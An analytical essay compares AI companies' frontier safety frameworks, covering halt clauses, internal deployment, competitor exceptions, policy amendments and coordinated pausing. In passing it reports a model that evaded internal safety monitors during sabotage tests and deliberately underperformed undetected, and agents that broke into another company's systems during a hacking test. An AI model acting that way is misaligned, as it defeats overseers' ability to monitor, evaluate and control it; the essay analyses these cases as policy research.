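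The main change in version 2 is that OpenAI no longer has to place the risk remaining after safeguards in one of four named bands. Fortune (2025) reported version 2 as a loosening because OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with safeguards. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because the old medium-risk limit already applied to scores after safeguards.

Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, gives an idea of the evidence the company finds sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model's safeguards met the test for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after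 those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, and classifiers and monitoring back up the model's refusals. But both results compare Astra with Sol, a weaker model. The more damage a model can do, the fewer failures a company can tolerate, so Astra could fail much less often per request than Sol and still not be safe enough. OpenAI seems to have partly allowed for this, since it planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

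However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Under version 2 of the framework, the case for a model's safeguards should hold up against any such ability that OpenAI discovers. OpenAI responded that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when told to, and that it broke restrictions less often than Sol overall. That is reasonable, but it makes the case depend less on monitoring and more on the model's good behaviour. Six days later, OpenAI added to the card that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings.

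### A strong argument

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a developer whose model could help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons should have a strong argument that neither its products nor stolen weights will make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If the model could help with novel weapons, the argument has to cover well-resourced groups with skilled staff. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about SL4. That is the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND, and it should withstand most routine operations by the most capable state hackers.

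The requirements are strictest for automated AI research. The developer's safety argument must cover users backed by the most powerful states and company insiders, including the chief executive. The developer must also argue either that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own for some other reason.

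This standard is more informative than OpenAI's because it identifies whom the safeguards have to stop. It also leaves developers free to choose how. But "significantly more likely" is loose, because Anthropic does not specify whether it means a relative or an absolute increase. If a model raises a small group's chance of success this year from one in a million to three in a million, one analyst could say the chance has tripled and another could call the increase negligible.

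In its Risk Reports, Anthropic estimates the risk left from each threat after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 report bases its section on misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that they are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without Anthropic knowing about it. Four lines of evidence support the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that some of these make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

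Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose each of the four lines of evidence cuts the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three. If they are fully independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if a model that was good at hiding its goals would get past all four for the same reason, the combined factor might be closer to three. Judging which figure is closer to the truth takes far more expertise than checking whether a company has a bug bounty. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

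A company can stretch this standard by being easily persuaded. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. It also presents the strong argument as a recommendation for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

For automated research, the most serious threshold, Anthropic again commits mostly to a list of projects. It will keep logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and it will fund ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It will also improve its red-teaming until its testers are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. The company says it cannot unilaterally guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

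### The halt clause

OpenAI had not specified safeguards for Critical capability when it wrote version 2 of its framework. The framework instead requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This requirement is worded almost identically for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement.

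OpenAI's clause is unusual because it makes stopping the default if the company reaches a threshold without safeguards ready. Companies often leave the safeguards for their highest thresholds until later, and may then reach one with nothing ready and no rule about what to do next. The clause is a sensible way to handle ignorance, and on paper it is one of the strictest promises any AI company has made.

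The word "specified" is ambiguous, because OpenAI could satisfy it by publishing a document without building any safeguards. Elsewhere, version 2 requires any Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The most natural reading is therefore that OpenAI has to write down a standard and meet it before work continues. But OpenAI would again decide what counts as sufficient.

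"Further development" is also vague. It could mean all training of that model, training of any model at least as capable, or only the steps that would make the model more capable. Companies rely largely on training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a company that stopped all training could not finish some of the safeguards it was waiting for. Version 2 has no exception for safety work, though OpenAI would almost certainly need one.

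OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It hadn't finished that update by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

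*Path to Astra* instead describes OpenAI's requirements for a Critical cyber model. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or to attack such targets from start to finish. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes without permission. These requirements are more specific than version 2's, but OpenAI published them on the same day it confirmed Astra was Critical, when much of the work was already done. Whether the company kept to the halt clause in the meantime is debatable, since it held back only some of Astra's development.

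### What each company promises to stop

A company's framework determines what it must do when a safeguard is missing. The company may only have to improve its security while other work continues, or it may have to withhold the model from customers, limit what its own staff can do with it, or stop training.

For High models, OpenAI chooses among these by domain. A model that is High in biology needs strong security, and needs protection against misuse before external deployment. One that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For AI self-improvement, the framework's table requires only strong security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The gap is odd because a model that does a lot of AI research has unusually good opportunities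 to tamper with its successors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group must also try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours lighter responses wherever they would be enough.

The table below compares what the main companies have promised. The entries for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks.

| Company and framework | Operative words or condition | What stops |
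|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025), High | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before they are deployed" | Release, and in cybersecurity also large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025), Critical | "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards | Development |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (14 May 2025) | Commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Development and deployment |
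| Anthropic, version 3.0 (24 February 2026) | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Development and deployment, but only in those scenarios |
| Google DeepMind, version 1 (17 May 2024) | "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | Development or deployment, or neither if it chooses additional protocols |
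| Meta (as of December 2025) | Sets conditions for halting both | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | Sets conditions for halting both | Development and deployment |
| Amazon (as of December 2025) | Sets no condition for halting development | Release at most |
| xAI (as of December 2025) | Sets no condition for halting development | Release at most |

METR counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both, but Google DeepMind's entry in the table shows that such conditions don't always commit a company to halt.

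Anthropic's change is the largest in the table. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original commitment as requiring Anthropic to have its safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI's halt, by contrast, begins once a model is already Critical. Since February 2026, a missing safeguard alone has not been enough to make Anthropic delay, because the decision also depends on what its competitors are doing. Version 3.4 of the RSP, from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

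A company that promises only to withhold release can still use a dangerous model internally and keep making it more capable. That promise may be adequate when the danger comes from customers, such as a novice who wants help with a weapon. It does not prevent theft of the weights or harmful actions by the model itself, since both can happen before release.

### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure how much these promises commit companies to. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes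 with quotations from the framework, reasons for the score and suggestions for improvement.

In the study's model, a good framework makes an if-then commitment based on two measurements. A "key risk indicator" measures how dangerous a model is, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. If the company can't reach that control level, the framework should commit it to pausing development or deployment until it has sufficient controls. This condition for restarting is stricter than the one in OpenAI's clause, which uses the word "specified", because the controls have to exist.

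The frameworks scored poorly by this standard, with a median of 18 percent overall, a high of 34 percent for Anthropic and a low of 8 percent for Cohere. The study scored them before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the study's criticism of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" applies equally to "sufficiently". Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them in advance. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system were especially thin, and often amounted to a description of open research problems.

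The study scored whether companies' published documents contained commitments, not how good those commitments were or what the companies did, and the scoring involved judgement. A low score therefore does not show that a company is behaving dangerously. Aviation and nuclear power also had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Comparing the companies with each other avoids this objection. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so most of the gap between a typical company and that figure comes from commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

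Vague wording matters more now that some of these documents have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could prove much more easily that a company had not halted development than that it had not sufficiently minimized a risk.

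OpenAI's halt clause, however, appears to be outside the document that California would enforce. To comply with the state's law, OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which is separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The top cyber tier in the newer document describes nearly word for word the same abilities as Critical in the older one, but the consequence is milder. If the residual risk is too high, "the model is not deployed" until further measures reduce it. The document contains no instruction to halt development, though it says a model with acceptable risk may be approved for continued development, which suggests that one with unacceptable risk may not be. The newer framework does cover smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

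### Whether internal use counts

A promise not to deploy a model is much weaker if it doesn't cover the company's own use. AI companies use their own models heavily, often before anyone else has access. Anthropic's first policy applied its deployment measures to its own staff as well. Most of OpenAI's safeguards for High models, by contrast, apply only to external deployment, although it does test significant agents that it uses only internally. Under version 2, OpenAI could use a model that is High in biology across the company without the misuse protections it would need before giving customers access. That is defensible if OpenAI can trust its staff more than the public, but it assumes that no employee is malicious and that nobody outside gets hold of an employee's account.

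Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy deals with internal use mainly by requiring reports. The company's Risk Reports must cover, at a minimum, any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But a duty to publish reports doesn't by itself limit what staff may do with a model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

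OpenAI went further for Astra because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions, monitoring of all its actions and reasoning, and an alignment test that a version must pass before staff can use it. According to the system card, staff also first used Astra under restrictions before OpenAI made it more widely available as a coding agent.

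Even a broad definition of deployment can leave out the period when a company is training and testing a model. In the summer of 2026, agents powered by an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI was measuring what the model could do, which safety frameworks require. No customer was using the model, and OpenAI's staff were not using it for their other work. A company that limited only deployment, internal or external, would have had no rule against running that test in an insecure environment.

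OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. The new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks, which gives a company a strong incentive to decide that some kinds of work don't need it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the main protection was containing models in isolated environments.

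### How a halt ends

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a length for a halt. This is reasonable because nobody can know in advance how long a missing safeguard will take to build, and a company could let a fixed period run out without building it. The halt should instead end when a condition that somebody can check is met, but the frameworks are weakest at setting such a condition.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a pause ended once the safeguards were ready or the test turned out to have been too cautious. Version 3.0 adds a condition unrelated to safety. If Anthropic is ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Another company's progress could therefore end the delay even if the model were no safer.

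In the halts OpenAI has described, it decided the conditions for resuming after it had stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that staff had been trying out a model trained for very long tasks when it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring that follows a whole task, and gave users more control. This was probably the right order, since nobody can write a test for a failure they haven't imagined. But nobody outside the company could have known beforehand what OpenAI would require before restoring access.

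For Astra, the clearest conditions applied to individual pieces of work. A training run or test that did not meet the new security rules stayed paused until staff moved it to a more secure environment, and safety research went first. For the largest training run, OpenAI wanted in August to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but did not specify how much evidence or what kind. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

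The same August announcement contains a much more exact rule for small-scale pauses. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity by a model. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has not published anything as definite for restarting a frontier training run.

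## Exceptions for competitors, and the right to change the policy

A company with a strict rule about halting can still avoid halting by lowering the safeguards it requires or by changing the policy. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower safeguards when a competitor has been careless. Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026, and whether the company must delay a model now depends mainly on what its competitors do.

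### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
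- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up this claim.

The argument for the clause rests on marginal risk, the risk one company's model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Anyone blocked by OpenAI's filters could download the rival's model instead, so the filters would stop few terrorists while still hindering honest biologists.

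The argument is much weaker for a model that might misbehave on its own. A rival running a model that could sabotage its overseers does not make it any safer for OpenAI to run another one. The clause uses the same words for both kinds of danger, so its effect depends on how honestly OpenAI applies the condition about overall risk.

That condition also has a gap, because each company would apply it only to its own change. If five companies with the same clause each raised the overall risk by 2 percent, each could call its own share insignificant, but together they would have raised it by about 10 percent. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival doesn't help much, because almost any safeguards would meet it if the rival has none.

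Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, since anyone can check whether it has been met and no company would want to make the announcement. But OpenAI can also take its rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary.

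The clause could shorten a halt too, because OpenAI could specify adequate safeguards for a Critical model sooner if it had lowered the standard.

Unlike METR's 2023 exception, the clause does not require OpenAI to first try other ways of stopping its rivals or to admit that its own work is unsafe. But it is narrower in that it covers only changes that leave the overall risk about the same.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

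Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It said that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not arisen yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

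The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans whatever others do. The recommendations describe what it thinks all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to promote them by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and lobbying.

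Many of Anthropic's own plans appear as goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that Anthropic grades itself on. The company can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken goals just because it failed to meet them.

One of these goals was for Anthropic to match or outdo its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027, which it had only "moderate confidence" of achieving. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September, and completed the goal on 6 October.

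So a nonbinding goal can still lead to real safety work. But missing the deadline would not have required Anthropic to delay any model, and Anthropic judged its own success. Some goals were also much easier. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which did not require achieving the security they are meant to provide. Anthropic had met that goal by 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect.

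The policy also has its own version of marginal-risk reasoning. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies. If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high but goes ahead partly because of what its rivals are doing, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also cover the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if this reasoning played a major role in the decision.

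Anthropic's clause requires more disclosure than OpenAI's but gives the company more freedom to act. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Anthropic has set no such limit, so it could go ahead with a model it considered dangerous as long as it explained why the benefits justified the risk.

### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the policy sets out three scenarios in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. Two of these scenarios can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research.

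Under its "Anthropic in the lead" rule, Anthropic delays until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead. The rule applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one.

The case "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does.

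"General upleveling" applies when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay.

The table below applies these rules to some situations that could arise.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, a clear lead and no strong safety argument | Yes, until it has the argument or loses the lead |
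| All its close competitors have strong safety measures, and its own are weaker | Yes, until it matches them |
| At least one close competitor has weak safety measures | No |
| It cannot tell how close or how careful its competitors are | No, unless its best judgement is that one of the two delay scenarios applies |
| Its model could help make novel biological weapons but is not "highly capable" | No |

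The third row describes the situation that worries people most, and it is probably also the most likely. One careless competitor close to the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from any obligation to delay. The last row covers models that could help make weapons. The old policy might have required a pause if such a model lacked safeguards, but Appendix A has no such rule.

Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It has to delay only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence, so uncertainty about competitors favours going ahead. Under its October 2024 rule on capability thresholds, uncertainty had been a reason for caution.

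Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. The current text adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The company has since held back a model, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The latest version, 3.4, keeps the three scenarios but changes when they apply. Anthropic revised its research threshold in July 2026, which also changed the definition of "highly capable". If AI did most of the company's research but overall progress stayed steady, neither delay scenario would apply unless its models could also replace all its research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so whether it has to delay now depends on its competitors and on how its safety measures compare.

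### Does a lone pause lower the risk?

Anthropic's collective-action argument depends on whether a company that pauses alone removes more risk than it adds. Pausing removes some risk because the company finishes its safeguards before continuing, but it may add risk by letting rivals win the company's customers and staff and gain influence over how the industry develops.

The numbers below are invented chances of a catastrophe over some fixed period for two imaginary companies, one with weak safeguards and one with fairly good ones. Both companies face the same rivals, and the chances are small enough to add together without much error.

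| Invented example | Company with weak safeguards | Company with fairly good safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from its own models if it continues | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Risk from its own models if it pauses to improve safeguards | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Risk from rivals if it continues | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Risk from rivals if it pauses | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| **Total if it continues** | **5.0%** | **3.8%** |
| **Total if it pauses** | **4.1%** | **4.1%** |

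If the company with weak safeguards pauses, it removes 1.5 percentage points of risk and adds 0.6 through its rivals, so it should pause. If the company with fairly good safeguards pauses, it removes only 0.3 points and adds the same 0.6, so overall risk rises slightly. A careful company therefore has a stronger case for continuing than a careless one, which is a problem because nearly every company thinks it is careful.

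Nobody can measure most of these quantities well. Estimating the risk from the company's own models requires judging how well safeguards would work against attackers who have not tried yet, and whether the models have dangerous goals that tests have missed. The change in risk from rivals is even harder to estimate, since nobody can observe the same industry both with and without the pause. For the company with fairly good safeguards, the pause would be worthwhile if it raised the risk from rivals by 0.2 points but harmful if it raised that risk by 0.6, and no forecaster could reliably tell those apart.

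A pause by a leading company might even lower the risk from rivals, if it alarmed governments or other developers enough to make them more careful. Holden Karnofsky doubts this. He wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that there may be a long period when a company can't show that its model is safe but also can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. He expects that outsiders would probably treat a pause during that period as a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone to warn others might someday be the best option, but he doesn't want the company bound to do it.

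Appendix A fits this argument fairly well. A pause adds little risk if Anthropic has a clear lead, because rivals gain little opportunity, or if all its close rivals are careful, because letting them get ahead is less dangerous. But the appendix leaves out the example's company with weak safeguards, which should pause even though its rivals are careless. The collective-action argument is a good reason to drop an unconditional promise to pause, but not to exempt every company that has a careless competitor close behind.

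Anthropic could have promised to pause unless it published an estimate showing that the added risk from rivals would be greater. The estimate would have been very rough, and Anthropic would have had a lot of money at stake in the result, but it would have had to justify continuing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to analyse the competition in a Risk Report only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies on marginal risk.

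### The power to amend

All of this happened through an ordinary amendment. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not need consent from anyone outside its governing bodies or have to give advance notice. The same rules apply whether an amendment loosens or tightens the policy, although delaying amendments that loosen it by a few months would give staff and outsiders time to object.

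Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports. Others removed or narrowed a requirement shortly before it would have mattered. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, and it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model that month.

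Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It had found that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so a rule built around levels added complexity. It defended the change on insiders by arguing that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. These arguments are sensible and might have persuaded an independent body, but the company that had to meet the requirement also decided to relax it.

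OpenAI also used its right to change its policy when it rewrote its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. It said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. After that change, a model's skill at persuasion alone could not trigger OpenAI's promise to halt, however great that skill was.

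Companies need to be able to amend these policies. When Anthropic wrote its first one, language models were essentially chatbots, and it could hardly have predicted how people would use them in 2026. Karnofsky adds that a badly chosen commitment takes staff away from more useful safety work and encourages people to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. He thinks the old policy may have led Anthropic to focus too much on protecting model weights and too little on the many small, dull improvements that make a company generally secure.

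### The dispute over the broken promise

The most serious criticism of version 3.0 is that a company that drops a promise when it may soon have to keep it never really made a commitment. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of those people may have joined or supported the company because they believed it would stop.

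Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He had regarded the original policy as a first draft. But the only exception in the 2023 policy was for an extreme emergency, and he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

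The timing supports the critics. Karnofsky wrote in February that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. One of those thresholds was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In November, less than nine months after withdrawing the old promise, Anthropic announced that it had met the similar threshold in its new policy. If it had kept the promise, it might have had to pause. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that such promises are dropped as soon as they become inconvenient. That is a fair argument for acting early, but a company could use it to justify withdrawing any promise it expects to break.

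In its own explanation, Anthropic puts more weight on problems with the old thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but its results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but that is difficult with ambiguous evidence, and by 2026 the US government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

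These difficulties are real, but they don't by themselves explain the change Anthropic made. It faced the same ambiguity in 2025 and applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, which it could do at reasonable cost. Pausing over an ambiguous result would have been very expensive. The new research threshold has also proved ambiguous, so the cost of stopping probably contributed more to the change than the vagueness of the thresholds did.

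Anthropic also argued that some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND finding that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's own recommendations are less demanding, calling for roughly SL4 even for automated AI research. Karnofsky nevertheless saw no plausible way to protect the company's models against state-backed attackers within two years, unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its work so heavily that the effect was the same.

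He may be right about the engineering, but the original promise was meant for this situation, in which a company can build a dangerous model but cannot secure it. A company that promises to pause only when it can build the missing safeguards will mostly pause briefly, and will carry on when the safeguards are hardest to build.

The best defence of the change is that openness about risk is worth more than a promise the company would probably break. GovAI roughly agreed, preferring honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't follow, but it worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would pause alone for a significant time because of such a policy. If he's right, regulators are better off knowing it, because a false promise could persuade them to leave the problem to the companies.

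He also describes a problem that was hard to see from outside the company. Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but a rule that gives assessors a strong reason to find a model safe can bias their assessments.

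There is a little evidence that removing the penalty helped. Anthropic might have been slower to make its November announcement if a pause had automatically followed. But its models had improved a great deal since February, and METR had been examining the same question. Having independent assessors make the decision would also have reduced the pressure, without giving up the pause.

A frank report lowers the risk only if somebody acts on it, and Anthropic can be completely honest about a dangerous model and still release it. Karnofsky hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and shame companies with weaker reports into improving. He admits that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report, and that the pressure would depend on how much people care about AI risk.

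### Coordinated pausing

One company's pause can fail to reduce risk if its rivals carry on, so the obvious remedy is for them to pause too. In the invented example, the company with fairly good safeguards raised total risk from 3.8 to 4.1 percent by pausing alone. If its rivals also paused and cut their risk from 3.0 to 1.0 percent, the total would fall to 1.5 percent.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to organise this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Their scheme has five steps:

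1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the dangerous model and pause related work too.
4. Developers analyse the capability and put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

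The third step distinguishes this scheme from the promises in companies' frameworks. OpenAI's halt clause applies only to OpenAI, whereas under a coordinated scheme a dangerous finding at one company would also require a competitor to stop, even if the competitor's own model had not yet failed a test. The company that found the danger would therefore fall less far behind by admitting it, which would relieve some of the pressure on assessors that Karnofsky describes.

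Alaga and Schuett describe four ways AI developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause under set conditions, or hire a common auditor and agree to pause if any member's model fails the auditor's tests. A government could also require both the tests and the pauses. The voluntary version is the easiest to start, but a company can simply leave, as it can with existing promises. Companies that define dangerous capability differently could also disagree about whether a pause had begun, which a common auditor would solve.

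Competition law is a major obstacle to versions that rely on agreements between companies, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Such an agreement also has to include every developer close to the frontier. Karnofsky does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and believes some companies not far behind would treat a pause by the leaders as an opportunity. If he is right, an agreement among willing companies would mostly help the unwilling ones, and only governments could make a pause work. A single government could bind only the companies in its jurisdiction, so even a legal requirement might need an international agreement.

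Anthropic's scenario for competitors with strong safety measures is a much weaker form of coordination. Anthropic promises to match its competitors if all of them are careful, which requires no agreement and so may avoid the legal problem. But the promise takes effect only once Anthropic has strong evidence about every close competitor's safety measures. If the others adopted the same rule, each could wait for the rest to demonstrate their safety first, and none would have to delay in the meantime.

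## Who decides that the condition is met

Before a company holds back a model, someone has to judge that the model has crossed a threshold and that its safeguards are not good enough. At the leading companies, senior executives make both judgements. Boards can overrule them, and outside evaluators now see much more of the evidence than they did a year ago. The few people outside a company who can stop a model are government officials.

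### OpenAI

A decision at OpenAI starts with the Safety Advisory Group. Its members read the capabilities report on a new model and decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing. If it has crossed one, they also read the report on its safeguards. They can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release. The chair makes the final decision within the group.

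OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by stalling. Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. OpenAI intends the short terms to keep perspectives fresh, but they also mean that a member who often recommends delay can stay on only if reappointed by the leaders whose launches they advised delaying.

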